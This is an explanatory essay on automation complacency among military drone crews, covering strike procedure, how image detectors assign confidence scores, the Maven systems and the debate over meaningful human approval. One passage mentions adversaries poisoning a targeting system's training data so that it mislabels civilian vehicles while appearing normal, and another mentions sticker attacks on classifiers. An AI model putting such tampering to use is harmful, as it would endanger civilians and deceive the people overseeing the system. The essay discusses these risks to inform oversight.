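# Automation complacency in military drone crews and the risk of firing on a system's prompt

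## How drone crews, sensors and software work together in a strike

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes require. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots monitor instruments and autopilots that are nearly always right. Military drone crews now do similar monitoring while operating armed aircraft. A military drone is an uncrewed aircraft that people elsewhere control or supervise. Its crew, usually a pilot and a sensor operator, fly it, work its sensors and release its weapons. Software increasingly finds, tracks and labels objects in the sensor data, then presents some of them to a person as possible targets. This prompt may be a box drawn on the video, an alert or a recommendation to strike. The worry is that a crew who have seen many correct prompts will fire on a wrong one without checking it properly themselves.

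The risk that a crew will fire on a system's prompt depends partly on who else is watching, and a surprising number of people watch when the drone is a large one.

### The crew and the people around it

The MQ-9 Reaper is the best-documented large armed drone. The US Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (Air Combat Command, 2026) lists infrared cameras, daylight television, an image-intensified camera for low light, and a laser that measures range and marks targets. The main crew normally operates the aircraft from the continental United States over a satellite link. A second crew near the runway handles take-off and landing by direct radio because, as McCann explains in *It takes a team to fly a Predator*, satellite delay makes both awkward from a distance. This delay, called latency, is the time between an event and its appearance on the crew's screen, or between a command and the drone's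 response.

The pilot flies the drone and monitors the engine and data links. The sensor operator aims the cameras and the laser. An instructor quoted in *49th OG trains sensor operators produces instructors* (Paczkowski, 2024) calls sensor operators "the eyes". Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* also describes a mission intelligence coordinator, who talks to the unit the drone is supporting, and imagery analysts elsewhere who watch the same live feed. According to Clausen, the analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. The article is Air Force publicity and gives no error rate, but it describes the task adequately.

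The Reaper may not remain in service. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) puts losses in the war with Iran at 45 Reapers by 13 August, about a quarter of the fleet, and the Air Force is rushing to field a cheaper successor. The division of labour around the Reaper predates the current software, which has had to fit into it.

### One strike, from first sight to damage check

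*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, breaks a fast-moving strike into steps: find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by an assessment of the damage. Staff vet the target of a deliberate strike in advance through an air operations centre, while the target of a dynamic strike turns up when the aircraft is already overhead. Most strikes flown by the main Reaper wing are dynamic, according to an officer quoted in Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force account of the process. Suppose a Reaper is watching a road on behalf of a ground unit when a pickup truck leaves a compound with several men in the back.

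Without automation, a crew member finds a truck by sweeping a camera along the road. In DefenseScoop's *Marines pursuing AI for sensor autonomy on multi-mission tactical drones*, the Marine Corps programme director, Lt. Col. Leigh Irwin, describes a plan to automate this search. Crews would specify what matters to them, and the software would alert the sensor operator when it appeared. Irwin says the software would "inform the aircrew" and would not make decisions. Some years earlier, Ball (2020), in *AI-Powered Sensing Technology to be Developed for MQ-9 UAS*, reported a Pentagon contract to demonstrate software aboard a Reaper that would recognise objects and steer the sensors.

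Fixing the target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. A sensor operator zooms in step by step, refining the identification each time. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper drones* (2025) describes a payload, planned for the end of that year, that would automate this sequence to cut the crew's workload. It would also cut the time a person spends examining the target, which may matter more than the programme's officials acknowledge.

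Tracking software follows a moving object, such as a truck, by linking the box around it in one video frame to the best match in the next, based on predicted motion and appearance. A lone truck on an open road is easy to track. But if two similar trucks pass under the same bridge, the software may attach the track to the wrong one when they emerge, along with any label given to the first truck.

The decision to use force begins with the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), who is specially qualified to direct aircraft attacking near friendly troops. *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022) sets NATO's rules for qualifying JTACs and keeping them current, and an ordinary forward observer does not qualify under it. In Thompson's account, the crew tell the JTAC that they have a valid target, and the JTAC takes it to the ground force commander. The commander works with a military lawyer and a targeting specialist,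 who estimates the likely harm to civilians and property. If both are satisfied, the commander asks the first one-star general in the chain of command for approval. The process takes from a few minutes to several hours. Thompson wrote while the older MQ-1 Predator was still flying, and the rank required for approval varies with the theatre and its rules of engagement.

At this stage too, staff can now use software to merge video, radar and intercepted signals on one map, rank candidate targets, and compare the aircraft available to strike them. Such software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an action that a person may accept or reject.

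After a target is approved, the crew still need separate permission to fire. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the American doctrine for strikes near friendly troops, gives the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), or an equally qualified airborne controller, the authority to clear weapons release. The JTAC reads the crew a standard nine-line brief that includes the target's description, its location and the position of friendly troops. On every attack, the controller and crew must then confirm that the crew have found the target the controller means, a step the doctrine calls correlation.

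Correlation is a good safeguard against hitting the wrong truck, but a weaker one against choosing the wrong truck in the first place, since two people can agree on which vehicle they mean and both be mistaken about who is in it. The nine-line brief has no line for how the target was first noticed, or for the level of confidence that software assigned to it. A prompt can therefore reach a crew second-hand, as coordinates read out by a controller, and the crew may not know that they originated with software. In "bomb on coordinate", one of the two methods of attack in the doctrine, the crew need not see the target at all.

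After the JTAC gives clearance, the pilot squeezes the trigger and the sensor operator keeps the laser on the truck while the missile flies towards the reflected spot. If a child runs into view, the sensor operator may still have time to steer the missile onto empty ground by moving the laser. After the strike, the sensor operator makes the first damage assessment, a duty listed in *1U051*, MOS Roadmap's unofficial guide to the job. Image-comparison software can help to show that a vehicle has burned, but it is much harder to tell from the air who was in it.

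### How an image detector arrives at a label

Most of the prompts in this sequence begin with an object detector, a program that marks possible objects in an image with boxes and gives each box a category and a score. The detector processes the image as a grid of numbers, which record the brightness of each colour at each point, through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of texture, while later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a wheel arch or the outline of a cab.

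A detector's response to an image depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues illustrate this in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* with the straight line y = ax + b, where changing a changes how much x affects y. A detector has millions of such numbers. In training, engineers run it on images that people have labelled, measure how far its output is from the labels, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this until the error stops falling.

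The final layer gives each region of the picture a raw score for every category on a fixed list. A common way of turning raw scores z into confidence is the softmax formula:

confidence in category i = e^(z_i) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

Suppose the list is truck, car and bus, and the raw scores are 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are roughly 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 23.8, so the confidence in "truck" is 20.1 ÷ 23.8, or 84%. The screen shows a box marked "truck 0.84".

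The detector produces that number by dividing confidence among the categories on its list, so if the list has no tractor, a tractor pulling a trailer must still come out as some mixture of truck, car and bus. Many detectors add a "nothing here" category or score each category separately, which helps, but an unfamiliar object can still score highly as a familiar one. A score of 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right only if somebody has checked that boxes with that score are right about that often in similar conditions. The score also doesn't indicate whether the people in the truck are fighters. Even a correct label of "armed person" doesn't establish that in a district where civilians carry rifles.

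Engineers also set the minimum score an object must reach before the software draws a box around it. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more real objects unmarked, so one may be present even when the screen shows no boxes. The share of boxes that mark real targets also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines.

A detector's accuracy drops in unfamiliar scenes because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label. If most of the trucks in the training images stood on pale desert, photographed from one height with short midday shadows, the detector partly relies on pale ground and short shadows to identify a truck. When the same truck is filmed in snow at dusk, some of those cues are missing. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn that performance can degrade quickly under such a mismatch, though they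 also say the best models beat people on specific image tasks when the conditions match. A crew may have learned to trust a detector over months when it was accurate, and its confidence score does not reliably fall when the scene changes. An adversary can also cause a mismatch on purpose. For example, small stickers on a stop sign have led self-driving cars to misread it.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

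The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to put this kind of software to military use, chiefly because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its detectors reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, according to the investigation *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which also questions their part in harm to civilians. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that detects, identifies and characterises objects in imagery and video. It lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among Maven's achievements but gives no figures.

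The Maven Smart System is separate, although people often call both "Maven". It is the software platform, built mainly by the data company Palantir, that staff use to see the detections and act on them. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A detected object appears in a yellow box, and a person can confirm or correct its label. In public demonstrations, the user then selects the object, sees which aircraft or other weapons could reach it, compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack, all on the same screen. An algorithm ranks the options. Analysts can also use language models to ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

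Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. That was slow, but it also meant that more people handled each detection, and presumably some of them examined it. CSIS reports that in exercises a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that used more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also says the system speeds decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its figures cover only speed and staffing.

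Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The next month the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Harper also quotes Stanley as saying that Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, which is about 14 an hour across all weapons, not only drones. *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, on the military news site Sandboxx, gives the system's capacity as up to 1,000 nominated targets an hour. If both figures are sound, the software can propose targets some seventy times faster than the whole force was striking them, so much depends on whoever sorts the proposals.

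Most of that sorting happens at desks far from the cockpit, so a Reaper crew may attack something that was first marked with a yellow box without ever seeing the box.

### Small attack drones

The small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine have almost none of this apparatus. One person steers the drone through goggles or a tablet, using video from its nose camera, and the drone carries the explosive into the target. Teammates may have armed it, and a commander may be watching from a second drone overhead, but the drone's design does not require a controller's clearance or a lawyer's opinion before an attack. The video, prompt and trigger are on one screen, and an attack run can take less time than a JTAC needs to read a nine-line brief.

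Detection software has become light enough to run on small drones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe models that run on small, cheap processors, and date Ukraine's first installation of AI target identification on drones to 2023. They also list terminal guidance among the most promising uses. This software steers the drone onto a chosen target in the last part of its flight. (In American close air support doctrine, the term refers to people passing target information to an aircraft.) Typically the pilot places a marker over a vehicle, or accepts one that the software offers, and the drone holds its course even if jamming then cuts the link. Accepting the marker has therefore become very nearly the same act as firing, and no one can call off the attack if the link is lost.

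### Degrees of automation

Weapon systems are usually classified by what happens if the person overseeing them does nothing. With the Reaper, the crew must approve each action, so no missile is fired if they do nothing. Under management by exception, the system attacks unless a person vetoes it in time. Air-defence batteries have long offered a mode of this kind because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. In a third arrangement, a person sets the area, the hours and the type of target beforehand and then supervises. That person may be able to shut the whole system down, but does not decide on each target.

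One aircraft can combine several levels of human control. A drone might search for and track targets without anyone's approval but still need a person to fire. Describing it as a weapon under human control is then accurate for the last step, but explains little about how the target came to be on the screen. Many governments and campaigners therefore ask for meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand and govern a use of force as well as formally approve it.

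### Complacency, bias and related terms

Writers on automation use a cluster of overlapping words, and the pickup truck can serve to separate them.

A sensor operator might zoom in on every box the detector draws during the first hour of a shift, but by the ninth hour confirm them from the wide view. The operator has become complacent if the detector errs often enough for the difference to matter. Checking less is sensible when a tool has proved reliable, so judging whether a crew is complacent requires some idea of how often the tool errs and how much harm a mistake would do.

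Automation bias mainly concerns giving automated advice too much weight against other evidence. For example, an operator sees the label "weapon", studies the infrared picture and finds a long object that could as well be a shovel, but accepts the label anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include reduced monitoring. The narrower usage is worth keeping because a crew who looked and deferred to the system probably needs a different remedy from a crew who did not look.

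The resulting mistakes come in two forms. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when the crew report a weapon because of that label and the shovel's owner dies. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the system gave no alert, as when the detector doesn't mark a second car pulling up beside the truck and the crew fire because no box appeared around it.

Compliance and reliance may both be quite reasonable. An operator who swings the camera round whenever an alert sounds is complying. One who leaves the northern half of the road unwatched because no alert has come from there is relying on the system. A crew can do a lot of one and little of the other. Frequent false alarms, for example, tend to reduce compliance, while reliance falls more when the crew knows the system has missed targets.

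Dependence on automation is a state rather than an act. A crew is dependent when it can no longer do a task without the automation. For example, if the tracking software fails over a crowded market, a sensor operator who has not followed a vehicle by hand for a year might lose the truck within a minute. A crew that cannot tell when the track has jumped to another truck is also dependent, because it can no longer check the software. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues raise the possibility of moral dependence, in which people who hand over hard choices for long enough lose the skill of making them.

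Operators can also trust a system too little. An operator who switches the detector off after two false alarms, and then misses people it would have detected, shows algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. A crew should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. For example, the crew might rely on the detector over open desert at noon and doubt it in a town at dusk.

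### What "firing on a prompt" means

Crew members fire on a prompt when they release a weapon because a system has presented something as a target, without having judged from their own evidence that it is one. If a sensor operator sees the software's box around a truck, studies the truck, watches men unload a mortar and concludes that the label is right, the operator has used the prompt as a reason to look, and the crew would not be firing on it. A rough test is whether the crew would have identified the same target from everything else they had if the label had been missing. The test doesn't depend on the outcome, because a crew can fire on a prompt and still hit the intended people.

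This is different from a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons makes the same distinction, and counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can step in and stop it. A crew who fire on a prompt are not using an autonomous weapon by this definition, because the missile stays on the aircraft unless the pilot squeezes the trigger. The record of the strike will include a human approval, just as it would if the crew had spent ten minutes studying the truck.

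## Three views of what a crew's approval is worth

Most people in this debate want to keep human approval of attacks, but they disagree about what it is worth once software has influenced what the person looks at. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promised in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The Red Cross and critics of the software his forces use also want a person to approve each attack.

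Sceptics think approval tends to become a formality. Defenders of current practice think a trained crew with a well-tested aid can still judge soundly, and often better than a crew without one. Others believe, as a matter of principle, that a decision to kill must be a person's own judgment, however accurate the software becomes. Some people hold more than one of these views.

### Approval as a formality

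*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out the sceptics' case at length. ARI accepts that software can sort more sensor data than any staff could, give commanders an up-to-date picture sooner, and keep a drone operating when jamming cuts its link. But the conditions that make automation useful also make it hard to supervise. When there is too much video for people to watch, they can't check all of the software's work. When the aim is to act before the enemy does, each second spent checking reduces the advantage, and when a drone has lost its link, nobody can call it back.

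More accurate software only partly solves this, because an operator who rarely meets an error has little reason to expect one. Machine-learning systems can also fail without warning. ARI gives the example of Maven's image software, whose early training data came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When American staff tried to follow refugees in Ukraine with it after Russia's invasion, it was little help until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Those users noticed the problem, but a crew with a few seconds to decide might not. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the software labelled certain civilian vehicles as military but seemed to its operators to be working normally.

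ARI's main historical case is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could fly until a person took a deliberate step. An officer later ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. He either didn't know that his order would do this or had forgotten. The case is weak evidence of automation bias, since he hadn't accepted a wrong label despite contrary evidence, but it better supports the sceptics' broader claim that adding a human step to a procedure doesn't guarantee a human decision.

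The journalist Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, extends the argument to intelligence analysts. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst who had used AI wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the mistake. CNN, which broke the story, did not explain how the analyst had used AI or how the error was found. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, but that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. Such a claim reaches a crew as an intelligence report with a human author, so there is no prompt for them to distrust. A defender of human oversight could still fairly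 call the discovery of the error a human check that worked, although it came late.

Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. The magazine reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that up to 10% were wrong. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an operator's approval may have been worth little because of a policy set by commanders, and training the operator to be more sceptical would not have changed that policy.

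Sceptics can also point to the war with Iran, in which American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The law and policy site Just Security says this is ten times what staff could process before Maven, and asks how much scrutiny each target could have received.

At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, a hundred reviewers on duty around the clock would have allowed one person to spend 2.4 hours on each target. Twenty reviewers, the number that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed for targeting with Maven by Kahn and colleagues' account, would have allowed nearly half an hour. Staff had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. We would learn more from how many people examined each target, and for how long, than from the rate of strikes. Early in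 the war, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, did not know whether a person always approved the targets. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating says the likely cause was outdated data in the system. Just Security mentions more recent reporting which indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If that is right, ignoring those warnings was a different failure from trusting a machine too much, though it may support the sceptics' worry about speed.

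ARI, though sceptical, says a crew's approval can be meaningful if operators understand the targeting system and the situation, and can question the system's output. They need time, training and suitable displays to do this, and ARI wants Congress to set a minimum decision time by law. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval might not be enough.

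### Approval as trained judgment

Defenders begin with how people perform without automation. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. He said advanced AI can search large amounts of data faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately. He added that a good detector also needed tools suited to how people make decisions, so Maven's engineers worked with users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". This is plausible, because a sensor operator who no longer has to sweep a road for vehicles can spend longer studying a truck the system has found.

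Stanley gives no error rates, however, and he presents the speed and volume that alarm sceptics as achievements. He says in one place that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, though he may mean different stages of the process. A second look would be possible in a few hours but probably not in a few seconds.

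Soldiers also shoot the wrong people without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His mistake resembles automation bias with people in place of the machine, because he acted on the agreement of several trusted sources, and taking software away from a crew would not remove that danger.

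Yet Ramos still wants a person to make the decision, with AI informing them, because in his words "AI computes; it does not judge." He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. He objects most strongly to their use in ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

Rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A crew that dismisses a correct alert about an ambush may lose the patrol it is protecting. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less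 than harmful action, which may be one reason over-trust in AI gets more attention than under-trust.

Kahn and colleagues' experiment is the defenders' best evidence that military training can help. It compared how cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and young, university-educated members of the public used advice when identifying aircraft. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as the public did. They were also more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public responded about equally to tested and untested advisers. This looks like calibrated trust, but both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets were no better than the public in this respect. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference, and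 a cadet answering a short survey is in a very different position from a crew nearing the end of a long shift.

Defenders in the military add that care and effectiveness go together. In a memo to his commanders, Cooper wrote that a force which fights with discipline and obeys the law is "more lethal, not less", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). If he is right, the military has its own reason to make sure crews check their targets, since a missile fired at the wrong truck leaves the intended target intact. The memo shows what Cooper expects of his forces, but not whether they have the time to do it.

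### Approval as a person's own decision

Suppose two crews each strike a pickup truck carrying armed fighters, and both identify the men correctly. One crew watches the truck until satisfied about who is in it, while the other accepts the software's label in two seconds. Although the outcomes are the same, people who object on principle think something was wrong with the second strike, because nobody judged for themselves that those men should die.

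Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues in *The machines must not choose who dies* that a decision to end a human life "requires a conscience" and that nobody may delegate it to an algorithm. He sets aside disputes about accuracy and reliability and asks what people owe to others whose lives are at stake.

Opponents of autonomous weapons have often made the practical argument that machines can't tell civilians from combatants. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* cautions against relying on this argument too heavily, because better technology may overcome the problem and because the argument also suggests that machines may kill combatants freely as long as civilians are unharmed. The paper recommends the more fundamental claim that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield,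 which no improvement in accuracy can answer. But that claim needs a foundation, and human dignity is a disputed one. Sharkey (2018) notes that the concept is ambiguous and that other weapons also compromise dignity, and advises critics to draw on several kinds of objection.

The ICRC, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, calls for people to retain agency and intent in decisions to kill, whether the weapon is simple or sophisticated (ICRC, 2018). It says that developing, deploying and activating a weapon is not enough to meet this standard. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also raises the concern that moral responsibility could be diffused. When a programmer, a commander and an operator each contribute a little to a death, each may feel that somebody else decided on it.

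The ICRC's legal case relies less on pure principle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and can't delegate this to a machine. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its example is a bus that carries troops temporarily, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. This argument is about mistakes, so better sensors might weaken it.

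These proposals concern autonomous weapons, and the legal paper expressly excludes decision-support systems and software that only locks on to a target somebody has already defined. A crew who fire on a prompt would therefore fall outside its proposed rules. The moral reasoning still seems to apply to them. If switching a weapon on is too little human involvement, pressing a button without judging the target seems too little as well. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* says that AI should support human decisions rather than "impair or replace" them. Elsewhere, the ICRC warns that the speed and scale of decision-support systems might lead to "simple rubber-stamping", and that automation bias makes this problem worse. The ICRC agrees with the sceptics on this point, and adds a reason to object to rubber-stamping even when the target is correct.

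Politicians have also supported the principle. ARI reports that Vice President JD Vance has said humans must make decisions over life and death. The principle is easy to endorse in such general terms because they don't specify how much thought counts as deciding. ARI and its allies have urged Congress to be more specific by requiring that an operator have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Defenders reply that a commander who studies a system's test results and decides to rely on it has also exercised judgment, although about the system rather than the people in the truck.

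### What evidence would change their minds

Much of this disagreement is about facts that militaries could establish, such as whether crews stop checking. Sceptics expect checks to become more cursory as correct prompts accumulate, while defenders expect training to prevent this. Over several months, a military could record where sensor operators point the camera and how long they look before confirming a label, and plant an occasional false prompt. If crews kept catching the false prompts, sceptics would have to concede that people can work with reliable automation without approving whatever it suggests. Defenders could no longer rely on training alone if trained crews caught fewer as the months passed.

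The effect of delay probably differs between aircraft. A Reaper crew may wait an hour for a general's approval and have plenty of time to study the target, even though the video reaches them late. The pilot of a small attack drone may lose the picture just before impact. Useful evidence would include the time from prompt to weapon release, the age of the image on the screen, and how often somebody called off an attack between the prompt and release. Frequent late cancellations would suggest that crews can use the time they have. If crews with ample time almost never cancelled, even when the target later proved wrong, sceptics would need an explanation other than speed.

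The West Point results support the defenders on whether people follow bad advice, but the cadets had not spent weeks with a system that was nearly always right. A more telling test would give working drone crews several hundred correct labels on their usual displays, followed by a wrong one. Sceptics should soften their view if most crews rejected the wrong label. Defenders should soften theirs if experienced crews accepted it as readily as untrained people, or if training made crews reject more good advice along with the bad.

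To find out whether a human check lowers error, researchers would need to compare how software alone, a crew alone, and a crew using the software perform on the same scenes. They would need to count missed threats as well as wrongful attacks, because a crew that refused every prompt would never fire on a wrong one. Combat records are a poor substitute for this test. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so the finding can't establish that Maven caused harm either.

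One strike from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, is better documented. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Either the software found a threat that people had overlooked, or a commander approved an attack on civilians after a prompt, depending on who was in the vehicle. Even a detailed account of a single strike may not show whether the human check worked.

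Measurements can't show whether accuracy settles the moral question, but they can make each answer harder to defend. If software alone killed fewer civilians than crews using it, people who insist on human judgment would have to say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep it. Cooper faces the opposite difficulty because he has promised that humans will always make the final decision. If he would keep that promise even after software had proved more accurate than his crews, he too thinks something besides accuracy matters.

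## How light workload and reliable automation affect a crew's checking

The sceptics' prediction that crews will check less over time could hold even for diligent, well-trained crews, because a sensible person might take every step that leads to less checking.

Suppose a sensor operator starts work with a detector that labels vehicles correctly 99 times in 100. At first she checks every label, but she learns that a closer look rarely changes her mind. She also has radio calls to answer and a road junction to watch, so she checks fewer labels and spends the time on those tasks. So far the software has freed her attention, as its designers intended.

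If a detector is right 99% of the time and an operator checks one box in five, recognising every wrong label she checks, she will find only about one error in every 500 boxes. Because she doesn't see the other errors, the detector will seem to her to be right 99.8% of the time. The less she checks, the better the software seems, which gives her a reason to check even less. A strike may not correct her impression, because a damage check from the air can reveal little. Even an operator who checks everything may overestimate the detector early on, because at 99% accuracy the chance that the first 100 labels are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

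She also gets less practice at identifying vehicles herself. When the software makes a serious mistake, she may be out of the habit of checking and less able to recognise what she sees.

Researchers have tested the early steps of this process in drone simulators and found that attention shifts as the sceptics expect, but they have barely tested the later steps.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

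The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made much of this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers automate a job because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which often include taking over when something goes wrong. As the system becomes more advanced, more may depend on the remaining operator.

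Operators who spend their time monitoring also lose skills the job requires. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. A drone force might face a similar problem when the sensor operators who learned to search a road by hand retire.

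Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge described plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A sensor operator who has followed a pickup truck since it left a compound knows where it stopped and who climbed out. If she first looks at the truck when a prompt appears ten seconds before a decision, she has only the current image to go on.

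Watching for rare faults is hard even for a skilled person. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that nobody, however motivated, can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a crew that must press a button to confirm each label could do so without checking the label.

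Bainbridge's most serious irony is that if engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, the person who must approve those decisions has no good way to tell which are wrong. She called this "an impossible task". The problem applies only partly to drone crews. A sensor operator can check the label "truck" by looking at the truck, without knowing how the detector works, but can't do the same for a recommendation that software has assembled from radar, intercepted signals and a vehicle's past movements. The more sources a system combines, the more fully Bainbridge's problem applies.

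In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the idea to the usual remedies. They think that remedies such as training and written procedures can also add to the problem they are meant to solve. Neither paper reports an experiment on drone crews. The claim that these crews lose skill still rests on analogy, because the loss would take months to appear and the drone simulations described below lasted two hours at most.

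### Why boredom and overload can look alike

The leading psychological account of complacency comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The paper reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. It found that complacency occurs when people are busy with several tasks at once, though people often associate it with boredom. The manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and people tend to neglect the automated task because it seems to be going well without help. Attention is also central to automation bias in this account, since a person who pays little attention to the infrared picture is less likely to notice that it contradicts the label.

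If this is right, software that lightens the workload should leave a crew with more attention for checking, as defenders of current practice expect. But it doesn't explain boredom. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a lighter workload. An operator who has watched an empty road for hours would then have less attention available than a moderately busy one, and might not recover it in the few seconds after a prompt. Some researchers instead think that tired people lower their standards to save effort.

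A recording of a strike might look the same whether the crew was overloaded or bored. In both cases, the crew confirms a label within two seconds and nobody zooms in, either because the operator had no time to look or because they had time but had stopped paying attention. The cause matters because a second sensor operator would help an overloaded crew but could leave a bored one with even less to do.

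Simulations of drone work provide fairly good evidence that overload weakens checking. People can miss even a plain change on a busy screen. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) cite an experiment in which people noticed 79% of the changes in an icon's position on a military map, but only 37% when a distracting event, such as a window closing, happened at the same time. In their own simulation, participants supervised a drone and a ground robot while answering messages and watching a map for changes.

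With software that recognised targets for the drone, participants noticed more of the changes on the map, understood the situation better and reported a lower workload than when they did everything by hand. The improvements in workload and in noticing changes were larger when the software switched on only for people who had begun to miss changes. This is good evidence for the defenders' claim that an aid can help a busy operator notice more. However, these results don't show whether participants caught the aid's own mistakes.

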